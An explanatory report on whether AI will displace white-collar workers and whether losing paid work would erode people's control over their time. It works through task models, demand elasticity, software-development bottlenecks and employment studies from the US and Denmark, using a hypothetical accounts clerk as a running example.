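# AI, white-collar jobs and control over one's own time

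## What is being claimed about office work and about time?

White-collar work, or knowledge work, covers the management, professional, sales and office jobs that mostly produce information, decisions or communication, such as an audit, a ruling on an insurance claim or a sales email. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now produce many of the same things. People who study or build these systems make two claims: that AI will displace a large share of white-collar workers, and that losing paid work could take away people's control over their own time, and with it their freedom. Economists mostly debate the first claim, while philosophers and political theorists mostly debate the second.

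### The economic terms, through one clerk

A hypothetical accounts clerk works 40 hours a week at a firm that sells building supplies. She spends 16 hours entering suppliers' invoices, 8 matching them to purchase orders, 6 chasing customers who pay late, 6 answering suppliers' queries and 4 helping to close the month's books. Each of these is a *task*, a unit of activity within a job. Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks because a machine usually takes over only some of them at a time, and the employer decides what to do about the rest.

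*Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do, or that researchers observe it doing. If a clerk has five tasks and AI could do two of them, entering invoices and matching them, her job is 40 per cent exposed. If those two tasks take up 60 per cent of her hours, exposure measured by hours is 60 per cent, but neither figure is a prediction of whether she will keep her job.

Measures of how exposed jobs are to AI disagree, which is a problem for the research. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a comparison of five such measures by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. Two count what workers actually do with a chatbot, one using records from Anthropic's Claude and the other from Microsoft's Copilot. The other three are based respectively on experts' judgements of which skills AI could replace, ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness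 for each task, and mentions of AI skills in job advertisements. Slok found that the measures of actual use are systematically lower, which may be because people have not adopted AI for some tasks it could do, or have not found it worth the cost. The five measures differ most for telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, whom commentators often describe as at risk.

*Automation* means that AI does a task in place of a person. For example, software reads an invoice and posts it without a clerk seeing it. *Augmentation* means that AI helps a person do a task better or faster. For example, software drafts a reminder to a late payer, and the clerk, who knows the customer, decides whether to send it or phone instead. A firm can often use the same product either way.

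*Displacement* is the loss of jobs or job openings because machines do the tasks. Suppose a firm with ten clerks automates its invoices and doesn't replace two clerks who retire. It has laid nobody off, but two jobs are gone, and the loss falls on people who would have applied for them and never learn of it. If the firm had instead kept all ten positions and had the clerks chase debts it used to write off, the automation would have displaced no one.

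The *labour share* is the fraction of national income that goes to workers as pay; the rest goes to the owners of capital. A firm that adds £1,000,000 of value a year and pays £700,000 of it in wages has a labour share of 70 per cent. If it replaces two clerks on £30,000 each with a £20,000 AI subscription, the wage bill falls to £640,000 and the cost of the subscription reduces value added to £980,000. Labour's share falls to about 65 per cent, and the owners get £40,000 more than before. Whether the national figure changes depends on what happens elsewhere, including whether the two clerks find work that pays as well.

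### The displacement claim

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, published a statement of a few sentences titled "We Must Act Now". Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists the statement's organisers as the economists Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of Toronto and Anton Korinek of Virginia, and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The signers cross the usual political lines and include both Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen. By 15 July the list was approaching 2,000 names, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, according to KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), and Korinek is on leave from Virginia to work at Anthropic. People at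 these companies know the systems well, but they also have an interest in the world thinking the systems are powerful.

The signers write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". They think this could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time, bringing risks such as "large-scale job displacement" and possibly major gains in living standards. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of this now, and to build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people, with more augmentation and less automation.

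The statement leaves out a good deal, and the organisers could hardly have won so many signatures otherwise. Silicon Canals notes that it has no forecast of net employment, no timetable for what AI will be able to do, and no estimate of how people will divide the gains. The statement also does not single out office work or mention anyone's time. UVA Darden (2026), Korinek's own business school, presents it as the view of its individual signatories in an unsettled debate. One signatory, the Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz, signed it but told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that the text was too weak because it gave governments no principle to pursue.

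Economists outside the list disagreed about jobs. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) includes a summary of a Wall Street Journal survey from the month before, in which half of 16 leading economists expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net growth. Many workers could still lose their jobs with no net change, provided that enough other jobs appear, and those jobs would be little help to a 55-year-old clerk if they were in another city.

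The sharpest public objection came from John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution, who asked how policymakers could steer a technology "before they have any idea what they're doing". He added that nobody steered the steam engine, and that the people who steered nuclear power destroyed it. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, Nobel laureate and signer, answered that companies are already steering. He argued that their pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across all cognitive work, amounts to a plan for displacing humans from meaningful work. This is a good reply to the idea that doing nothing is neutral, but it doesn't answer Cochrane's point that policymakers know too little to steer. The organisers partly concede that point, with Cunningham comparing the situation to "driving in the fog".

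Acemoglu told Guggenheim that it was unrealistic to expect AI to do 40 or 50 per cent of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, a forecast Acemoglu attributed to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Acemoglu was certain, however, that AI could do 10 per cent of tasks or jobs within ten years, and said the disruption "would be huge". Guggenheim's summary instead describes 10 per cent job displacement as likely. But the share of work AI can do is a measure of exposure, and displacement also requires employers to act on it.

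### What AI systems can do at the end of 2026

The displacement claim depends on AI being able to do more than short, simple jobs. METR tracks this with a measure called the *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model should complete half the time. When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a human about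 a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

These results extend the question from factory work to office work. Welding robots replace manual work, and older office software replaced calculation and filing where a programmer could write down the rules in advance. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Like much white-collar work, they involve sitting at a computer, reading, trying something, seeing that it has failed and trying again, often with no fixed procedure.

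A model with a long horizon is still some way from being able to do a whole job, and METR gives three reasons. Horizons are measured against people new to the work, such as recent hires, whereas an accounts clerk has years of context and knows which supplier always bills twice. The tasks come from a few technical fields. Most jobs also involve other people and have no automatic score. Horizons can differ widely between fields. In January 2026, METR (2026) put those for visual computer use, where a model works through screens and menus as a clerk does, at 40 to 100 times lower.

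Models are also weak at judgement. METR had them design new AI evaluations, and its staff scored the results and found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving at this task, though. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on it, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below the bar.

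How far the benchmark carries over to ordinary work is in dispute. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies with extrapolations from METR's chart. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as roughly 16 and 9 minutes. These figures come from research at two AI companies, so they don't apply directly to accounts departments, but they are a reason not to treat a week-long benchmark task as a week of anybody's job. The trend looks more reliable than the horizon lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in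 every variation, while a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

### The time claim

*Control over one's time* means the power to decide what to do with a substantial part of one's hours, with the means to act on the decision and without needing anyone's permission. If the clerk retires on a good pension, she has this control. If the firm lets her go and she lives on a benefit that requires her to log job applications and attend appointments, she has just as many hours off work but much less say over them.

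The claim about time has several independent versions. The most familiar is that people without wages lose the power to decide how they live, because whoever supports them can set the terms. Another is that employers who add new duties, or companies that sell attention, capture the hours that automation frees. The most abstract is that if nobody has to work for a living, the idea of freedom over one's time stops making sense, because its meaning came from the contrast with time owed to somebody else. The philosopher Adrian Johnston and the political theorist Jan Wasserziehr are among those who have written about what the end of paid work would mean for freedom.

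All of these claims go against an older, more cheerful expectation that machines will do the work and people will have the time. Its best-known proponent, John Maynard Keynes, predicted in 1930 that a fifteen-hour working week would come within a century. On this view, the clerk's 24 hours of invoices are a burden, and a machine that takes them over makes her freer. Optimists and pessimists can agree on how many tasks AI will take over, but they disagree about whether the clerk will then have an income and who will decide how she spends those 24 hours.

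### Why one claim can hold without the other

Mass displacement could leave people freer. Suppose AI does all the accounts work in the country and every former clerk receives a secure, unconditional income that is enough to live on. Then the displacement claim is true, but the income version of the time claim is false.

Workers can also lose control over their time while keeping their jobs. Suppose the building-supplies firm keeps its ten clerks but brings in software that times each invoice and assigns the next task, and managers now expect replies in the evening because drafting one takes seconds. Payroll statistics would not change, so a researcher could find no effect of AI on employment without learning anything about these clerks' time.

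The versions also require different amounts of displacement. Freed hours can be captured without any displacement. The income version applies to each person who loses a wage and has nothing adequate to replace it, so it could hold for thousands of people in an economy that is otherwise near full employment. The conceptual version requires paid work to end for almost everybody, far more than the tenth of tasks or jobs that Acemoglu expects AI to be able to do within a decade.

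## How does automation change the demand for office workers?

If software takes over the 24 hours a week that the accounts clerk spends entering invoices and matching them to purchase orders, her employer may need fewer clerks, the same number or more. The standard economic model allows for all three outcomes. It divides work into tasks and determines whether a person or a machine does each one. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out a version that much of the later research on AI builds on.

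### Three effects on labour demand

An industry's work can be modelled as 100 tasks, ordered from those that suit machines best to those that suit people best. Machines do the first 30 and people do the other 70. In the simplest version of the model, where each task accounts for a fixed share of costs, the labour share is 70 per cent.

Suppose AI becomes able to do five more of these tasks, and firms use it because it is cheaper. Work moves from people to capital, and the labour share falls to 65 per cent. This is the *displacement effect*. In the model, automation always lowers the labour share of the industry that automates.

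The *productivity effect*, by contrast, increases demand for workers. Cheaper production raises the industry's value added, and the extra output requires people to do the 65 tasks that machines still can't do.

To compare the two effects, Acemoglu and Restrepo look at the wage bill, the total that employers pay for labour. It equals value added multiplied by labour's share of it, so labour demand falls when value added grows too little to make up for a smaller labour share. For example, an industry with £100 million of value added and a 70 per cent labour share pays £70 million in wages. If automation cuts the share to 65 per cent, value added must rise to about £107.7 million to keep the wage bill the same. If it rises by only 5 per cent, the wage bill drops to £68.25 million, even though the industry has become more productive. The drop may come through fewer jobs, lower pay or both, and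 this version of the model doesn't determine which.

The size of the productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. If a clerk costs £30,000 a year, a system that does the same work for £5,000 saves £25,000, while one priced at £28,000 saves only £2,000. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the second kind "so-so technologies" and argue that they threaten jobs and wages more than highly productive ones do. Their example is automated customer service, which replaced human agents even though most people consider it poor. By the same logic, automation is better for labour demand where wages are high and workers are scarce.

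The argument holds when the set of automated tasks is fixed, but a brilliant technology may also take over many more tasks, leaving fewer for people to do as output grows. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds that if machines can do everything, labour's share of income falls sharply, while wages may rise or fall.

The third effect comes from new tasks. If five new tasks appear at the right end of the row and five old automated ones drop off the left, people do 70 tasks out of 100 again. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the *reinstatement effect*, and in their model it always raises labour demand. Software took over some office tasks but created others, such as app development, database design and computer security. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 came in occupations where job titles or tasks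 changed.

New work can also appear outside the industry that automates. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters replaced manual work, the labour share in US farming fell from 33 to 17 per cent. Total labour demand still rose, because activity moved to industry, which was more labour-intensive. Industry's labour share rose from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent in 1890. Some of the new jobs involved clerical work, which AI can now partly do.

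In the model, new tasks don't necessarily arrive fast enough to offset the displacement of workers by automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that from 1947 to 1987, displacement cut US labour demand by 0.48 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent. From 1987 to 2017, they estimate, displacement cut demand by 0.70 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35 per cent, an imbalance that reduced labour demand by about 10 per cent in total. They infer these figures from changes in each industry's labour share that wages and the cost of capital don't explain, and they assume competitive markets. If firms gained market power and kept more of their revenue as profit, they would count the resulting fall in labour's share as displacement too.

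### A formula for one occupation

The task model describes whole industries and economies. For a single occupation, a much simpler calculation shows what the outcome turns on.

Employment in an occupation equals the labour needed for each unit of output multiplied by the number of units that customers buy. Suppose AI cuts the labour per unit by a share s, so that each unit now needs (1 − s) times as much labour as before. Suppose also that the price falls in step, to (1 − s) times its old level. How much more people then buy depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, e, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1 per cent. If e is constant, sales change by a factor of (1 − s) to the power −e. Multiplying the two factors gives the change in employment:

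new employment ÷ old employment = (1 − s)^(1 − e)

In *AI and Jobs*, Bessen (2018) derives the equivalent rule for small changes: when output per worker rises by 1 per cent, employment changes by (e − 1) per cent.

Suppose AI saves 30 per cent of the time on tasks that take up half of an occupation's hours, so s is 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. For an occupation of 1,000 people, three values of e give very different results.

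| Elasticity e | Output, as a multiple of the old level | Employment, as a multiple of the old level | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 922 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.18 | 1,176 |

The technology is the same in every row, so the results differ only because customers respond differently. A more capable AI would raise s, which would make the rise or fall in employment larger. If s were 0.5, employment would fall to 0.71 times its old level at e = 0.5 and double at e = 2.

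Optimists about office work in effect assume that e is above 1. Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok expects a "Jevons employment effect" in legal, consulting and financial services. The name comes from William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that using coal more efficiently could lead people to burn more of it. According to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*, OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, stated this condition at a European Central Bank forum in June 2026, saying that people might buy more of something that gets cheaper "if demand is elastic".

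Bessen's history of three US industries suggests that demand is often elastic at first but later becomes inelastic. He estimates that the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold, but Americans bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the mills hired more people. Once demand was no longer elastic, production jobs in broadwoven textiles fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of imports.

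Price cuts raise demand less once people run out of uses for a product. Bessen writes for VoxEU that the average adult in the early nineteenth century had one set of clothing, so there was a large unmet need for cheaper cloth. By the middle of the twentieth century most closets were full, and further price cuts did little to increase cloth sales.

Demand for some office work may grow substantially as its price falls, as demand for cloth did in 1810. Many people who need a lawyer go without one because of the cost, so much cheaper legal services could attract many new clients. Demand for processing the clerk's invoices seems less likely to grow, like demand for cloth in 1995. A building-supplies firm receives about as many invoices as deliveries, and cheaper data entry won't lead it to order more stock. An outside bookkeeping company might gain customers, because some small traders who now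 keep their own books would pay for the service at a lower price.

### What the formula leaves out

The assumption that prices fall in step with labour is the most fragile one, because wages are only part of most prices. If wages make up half the price of a service, cutting labour per unit by 15 per cent lowers the price by only 7.5 per cent. At e = 2, employment is then 0.85 × 0.925^(−2), or 0.99 of its old level, and the gain of 18 per cent disappears. Market power has the same effect, since a firm with few competitors might pass on only half of its savings. The cost of the AI also reduces the saving.

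Other omissions make the formula too pessimistic. AI may improve quality or speed, so that customers buy more even at the old price. A company that gets its accounts two days after the month ends, instead of three weeks, may start asking for them weekly. New tasks, such as checking the entries that software has posted, also add work. The formula also holds wages and incomes constant and leaves out jobs elsewhere in the economy.

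The formula also assumes that if sales double, people do their share of every additional unit. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can fill positions with either people or AI workers. At a demand elasticity of 1.5, where the formula predicts employment growth, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points. The rise shrinks to 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and 0.3 points at 8. AI does about a third of the work in each case, but at high elasticities firms expand enough to keep their human workers too. The exact numbers depend on how the simulation works, but they give a reason to doubt that an elasticity above 1 is enough to protect employment when AI can take some of the new jobs.

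### Bottlenecks

In practice, s has a ceiling, which depends on the tasks that AI can't do. Entering and matching invoices takes 24 of the clerk's 40 hours. If software made those tasks ten times as fast, they would take 2.4 hours, and she could handle about 2.2 times as many accounts in a week. Even if software made them instantaneous, she could handle only 2.5 times as many, because chasing debts, answering suppliers and closing the books, which now take 16 hours, would fill her whole week.

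Economists measure how tightly tasks depend on each other with the *elasticity of substitution*. When it is below 1, the tasks are complements, and plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) works through a case with an elasticity of 0.5, in which better technology raises an occupation's output from 10 reports to about 13.3. This follows if the technology and the person count equally and the technology's contribution doubles. Output would stay below 20 reports however much the technology's contribution grew, because the person's contribution would be unchanged.

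The best evidence on how much bottlenecks matter comes from software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They followed three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit files while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work alone on an assigned task. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

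The number of *commits* (saved bundles of code changes) rose by 40 per cent with autocomplete, by 140 per cent once interactive agents were added, and by 180 per cent with all three. But the number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50 per cent, and the number of releases (packaged versions that people can install) by 30 per cent. Before a release, somebody has to review the changes, fit them together and decide that the product is ready.

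From this pattern Demirer and colleagues estimate a very low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between AI's output and human effort at each stage. In their model, if a 1 per cent increase in code raises the next stage's output by 0.5 per cent, even an unlimited supply of code would raise that output by only 26 per cent without more human effort at that stage. The real ceiling is higher because people would move some of their time there.

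Developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would exaggerate the tool's effect. To check this, the same study measured the effect of two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, had a lasting effect of about 23 per cent. The effect of interactive agents was 109 per cent, so busy periods can't explain most of it.

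The figure for releases is less certain. The study attributes none of the increase to autonomous agents because they couldn't publish releases themselves, but their code may have helped developers publish more. It also covers mainly public projects and leaves out software that companies write for internal use. Its tool data end in December 2025, and the effect of one tool, Claude Code, rose sharply when a better model arrived late that year. Some bottlenecks may have eased since then.

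Customers can be a bottleneck too. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in the total use of apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data don't show which. Review can also be a bottleneck. Scientific American reports that some open-source projects, which accept code from volunteers, are receiving more low-quality AI-written submissions that take up their core developers' time.

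Bottlenecks, the tasks that software cannot do, still need people, but not necessarily as many as before. Suppose a firm has ten clerks who each work 40 hours a week, and software takes over all their invoice work. If 160 hours of other work remain each week, such as phoning customers who pay late, that is enough for four clerks. The other six keep their jobs only if the firm finds more for them to do. Bottlenecks save jobs when they stop AI from reducing the labour needed per unit of output, or when cheaper output brings in enough new business to fill everybody's week.

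### Why beginners and experts fare differently

People with the same job title can spend their time on very different tasks. Suppose a trainee clerk spends 36 hours a week on invoices and 4 on other work, while a senior clerk spends 8 on invoices and 32 on disputes, debts and the monthly accounts. Software that handles invoices would do 90 per cent of the trainee's work, leaving the trainee with little to do. It would also free a fifth of the senior clerk's time, letting her do 25 per cent more of the work that still needs a person.

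Experiments that give workers an AI tool often find that beginners gain most. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes a study of customer support agents at a large call centre. An AI assistant raised the number of issues that agents resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average and by 30 per cent among novice and less-skilled agents. The most skilled agents did not speed up, and the quality of their answers fell slightly. Demirer and colleagues likewise found the largest percentage gains among the least active developers, though activity is only a rough guide to skill.

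These findings cover people who keep their jobs and get the tool, but employers decide how many such people to have. If a novice with an assistant resolves 30 per cent more issues, an employer needs about 23 per cent fewer novices to resolve the same number, and the formula applies to them as to anyone else. The gain may also lead the employer to replace expensive experts with cheaper novices, depending on how much of the experts' skill the tool can supply. AI supplies written-down knowledge more readily than what people learn through practice.

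AI tools may not supply judgement. SIEPR also describes an experiment that gave an AI assistant to entrepreneurs in Kenya. The less-skilled ones had lower revenue and profit than similar entrepreneurs without the tool, because they tended to act on generic advice that didn't suit their business. Stronger performers picked out the suggestions that suited theirs. A tool can bring a beginner closer to an expert when a job consists of separate questions with quick feedback, as in a call centre, but it can widen the gap when the worker must decide which answers to trust.

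Demand for a profession as a whole can grow without more demand for newcomers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The most reassuring argument about AI and jobs*, applies this to law firms, where cheaper legal work may bring in more clients but leave less of the routine work that firms used to give juniors.

### Why firms adjust by not hiring

When a firm shrinks by not replacing everyone who leaves, its hiring falls much faster than its employment. Suppose 15 of a company's 100 clerks leave each year and it normally replaces them all. If AI reduces the number of clerks it needs to 92, it hires only 7 people that year. Employment falls by 8 per cent and hiring by more than half. The company avoids redundancy payments, keeps the staff who know its customers, and can start recruiting again if the software works less well than expected.

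*Displacement Is Endogenous* presents a simulation in which reduced hiring accounts for more job losses than layoffs when demand is least elastic. In that case, people lose an average of 21.6 jobs per run, 13.0 through reduced hiring and 8.6 through layoffs, partly because firms later rehire most of the workers they dismiss. Layoffs account for the larger share at an elasticity of 2. The least elastic case fits what human resources executives report, who according to SIEPR see AI's effects more in avoided hiring and merged roles than in layoffs.

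Firms can also change what a job contains. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to classify the tasks in about 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. They measured each job's exposure to AI, meaning how far AI could speed it up, and found that exposure fell during 2023 before partly recovering. From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, 52 per cent of the decline came from firms advertising relatively fewer of the more exposed jobs. Another 39.5 per cent came from firms rewriting similar jobs to include fewer exposed tasks, and the rest came from the two changes together.

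The advertisements show the mix of jobs on offer, but not how many people firms employed or whether AI caused the change. Among senior jobs, about 71 per cent of the change came from firms shifting which positions they advertised. Among junior jobs, firms made larger changes to both the positions they advertised and the duties they listed, so a beginner who looked for the same job title in 2025 as in 2022 might find fewer advertisements, each with a different list of duties.

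## Has AI reduced white-collar employment overall?

Most researchers who have looked for an effect of AI on the whole workforce report a *null result*, meaning they found no statistically clear change. A null result can mean that AI had no effect or that the data are too noisy to show one. The evidence up to December 2026 rules out a collapse in office employment, but not losses of a few per cent. White-collar employment in the United States has fallen slightly since 2023, and nobody has established how much of the fall, if any, AI caused.

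### Comparing exposed and less exposed jobs

Researchers can't observe how many clerks firms would employ today if chatbots didn't exist, so they compare jobs that AI could change a lot, called exposed jobs, with jobs it could change little. Suppose a country had 1,000 accounts clerks and 1,000 gardeners in 2022, and has 1,020 clerks and 1,050 gardeners in 2026. Employment grew by 2 per cent for clerks and 5 per cent for gardeners. The difference of 3 percentage points is the *relative employment gap*, which is how far employment in exposed occupations has fallen behind employment in less exposed ones. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences* because it compares two groups' changes over time. A recession that hit both occupations equally would not change the gap.

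The gap measures the effect of AI only if the two occupations would have grown at the same rate without it. This is a strong assumption, because office software was replacing clerks long before 2022. Researchers check it with a *placebo test*, which runs the same comparison on years before generative AI could have had any effect. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) ran one on official US statistics for 686 occupations. Between May 2022 and May 2025, employment grew about 2.7 per cent less for each standard deviation of exposure (a typical distance from the average). Between 2016 and 2019 the figure was already 1.6 per cent, so much of the pattern may be older than generative AI. When they compared only jobs within the same broad occupational group, the 2022–25 figure fell to 0.7 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero.

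People who move between the two groups also distort the gap. If ten clerks lose their jobs and become gardeners, the country has 1,010 clerks and 1,060 gardeners. The gap grows from 3 points to 5, although clerks lost only 1 per cent of their jobs. If unemployed clerks instead stop hiring gardeners, both occupations shrink, and the gap understates the damage because it leaves out the losses they share.

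Finally, the exposure measure has to be a good guide to where people use AI, and the measures disagree, as Slok's comparison showed. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2025), a Washington think tank, repeated its analyses of the US labour market with five exposure measures from four research papers and found similar results with each, so the choice of measure probably doesn't explain why researchers keep finding so little effect.

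### What US household surveys show

The most closely watched tracker of AI's effect on jobs comes from the Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale. It uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the tracker's first report, which examined the *occupational mix*, the share of all workers in each occupation, over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of workers in the most at-risk jobs should have fallen. The researchers instead found a broadly stable labour market.

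A year later, the Budget Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The occupational mix had shifted, but the shifts did not clearly follow AI's arrival. A separate Budget Lab study by Martha Gimbel, Joshua Kendall and Ryan Nunn allowed for underlying differences between exposed and unexposed occupations and also found no relationship, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). However, the occupational mix cannot reveal job losses spread evenly across occupations, because it would stay the same if every occupation lost 3 per cent of its jobs.

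Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory looked at unemployment because someone who is unemployed wants a job and hasn't found one, whereas a fall in one occupation's employment may only mean that people moved to better work. Their paper, which Anthropic published in March 2026, uses a measure called *observed exposure*. They started with a list of the tasks in about 800 US occupations and an earlier rating of which tasks a language model could make at least twice as fast. They then used records of work done with Claude to see which of those tasks people give to AI. Tasks that Claude automates count fully, and tasks where it helps a person count half.

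By this measure, AI covers 75 per cent of a computer programmer's job and 67 per cent of a data entry clerk's. About 30 per cent of workers have no exposure, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards. Because the records include only Claude use, a task that people mostly give to another chatbot could count as unexposed.

Massenkoff and McCrory compared the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with workers who had no exposure. Since ChatGPT's launch, unemployment among the exposed workers has risen very slightly relative to the others, but they couldn't distinguish the increase from zero. The two groups are very different, though. The exposed workers earned 47 per cent more on average before the launch and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among the unexposed, who more often had to work in person. The groups may also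 have reacted differently to the rise in interest rates, which could hide an effect of AI or be mistaken for one.

They estimate that their method could detect a relative rise in unemployment of about 1 percentage point. That is enough to rule out what they call a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which the exposed group's unemployment rate would double from 3 to 6 per cent, but not smaller harm. A quarter of the US labour force of about 170 million is roughly 42 million people, and 1 percentage point of that is more than 400,000. The unemployment rate also misses some losses. An accountant who retires early after a redundancy, or takes a job in a shop, is not counted as unemployed. A graduate who has never had a job has no previous occupation for the survey to record, so slow hiring may barely show.

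Payroll records, which cover many more people than household surveys, show a small gap in employment growth between the occupations most and least exposed to AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that, among workers of all ages, employment had grown by 1.1 per cent a year since ChatGPT's launch in the most exposed fifth of occupations, against 2.0 per cent in the least exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the same payroll provider in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* and found no economy-wide displacement, but a 19 per cent gap among workers aged 22 to 25. By contrast, a study by Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis, cited by Stanford Digital Economy Lab, used US data up to 2024 and found more employment growth in the sectors more exposed to AI.

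### Danish workers who actually use chatbots

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard asked Danish workers whether they used chatbots, rather than relying on exposure alone, and linked the answers to government records of their pay and hours. An early version (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reported that any effect on earnings or recorded hours was smaller than 1 per cent. The revised version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), raises that limit to 2 per cent. Because both come from the same project, they are not independent findings.

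The 2026 version uses a late-2024 survey that about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered. It covers 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users in the same occupation, month by month, before and after ChatGPT's launch. Their records run to December 2024.

Workers who used chatbots with their employers' encouragement earned about 9 per cent more than similar workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to. But they already earned more before ChatGPT existed, and the difference did not grow afterwards, which suggests that using AI did not cause it. Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in earnings even among people who used chatbots daily or said that they saved more than an hour a day. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots stayed within 2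 per cent of what the comparison predicted, and these workplaces hired and lost workers at the same rates as others.

About 17 per cent of users whose employers promoted AI tools had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output, compared with about 8 per cent where employers had done nothing about AI. This is what Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect would look like inside a firm. Users were also more likely to have moved to a new occupation, often a better-paid one, but too few people moved to affect average earnings.

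A comparison of users with non-users can't detect an effect that reaches both. For example, a firm that hasn't adopted AI might freeze hiring because it expects AI to do the work. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore checked the 11 occupations as a group and found that their share of all hours and earnings in Denmark had stayed steady at 20 per cent. This makes a large loss that the comparison missed unlikely, at least up to the end of 2024. Most users then had chatbots, and agents that can finish long pieces of work alone came later.

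Among workers whose employers took no initiative, 41 per cent had used a chatbot at work, compared with 76 per cent of those whose employers encouraged it. If each of the extra 35 users in every 100 workers saves 3 per cent of their hours, the average saving in the 2025 version, a workplace that encourages chatbot use saves about 1 per cent more of its hours than one that does not. Even if the employer turned all of that extra saving into job cuts, the fall in total hours would be within the 2 per cent limit.

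### What the null results rule out

Meng and Chen apply similar reasoning to the US studies. In surveys between late 2024 and mid-2026, Americans reported using generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their work hours and saving 1.4 to 2.2 per cent. Meng and Chen ask what would have happened if every hour saved had reduced employment, which they call *full conversion*. This is an extreme case, because workers and employers also use saved time to produce more, do better work or take longer breaks. If the data can't rule out even a fall in employment that large, finding no significant effect is weak evidence that employers have turned little of the saved time into job cuts.

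Suppose an occupation does 10 per cent of its work with AI, and each hour of that work saves 0.36 of an hour. AI then saves 3.6 per cent of the occupation's hours, and employment would fall by about 3.6 per cent if employers turned all the saved time into job cuts. Meng and Chen express this as a response of 0.36, which is the fall in employment divided by the share of work done with AI. A response of 0 would mean that AI had no effect on employment.

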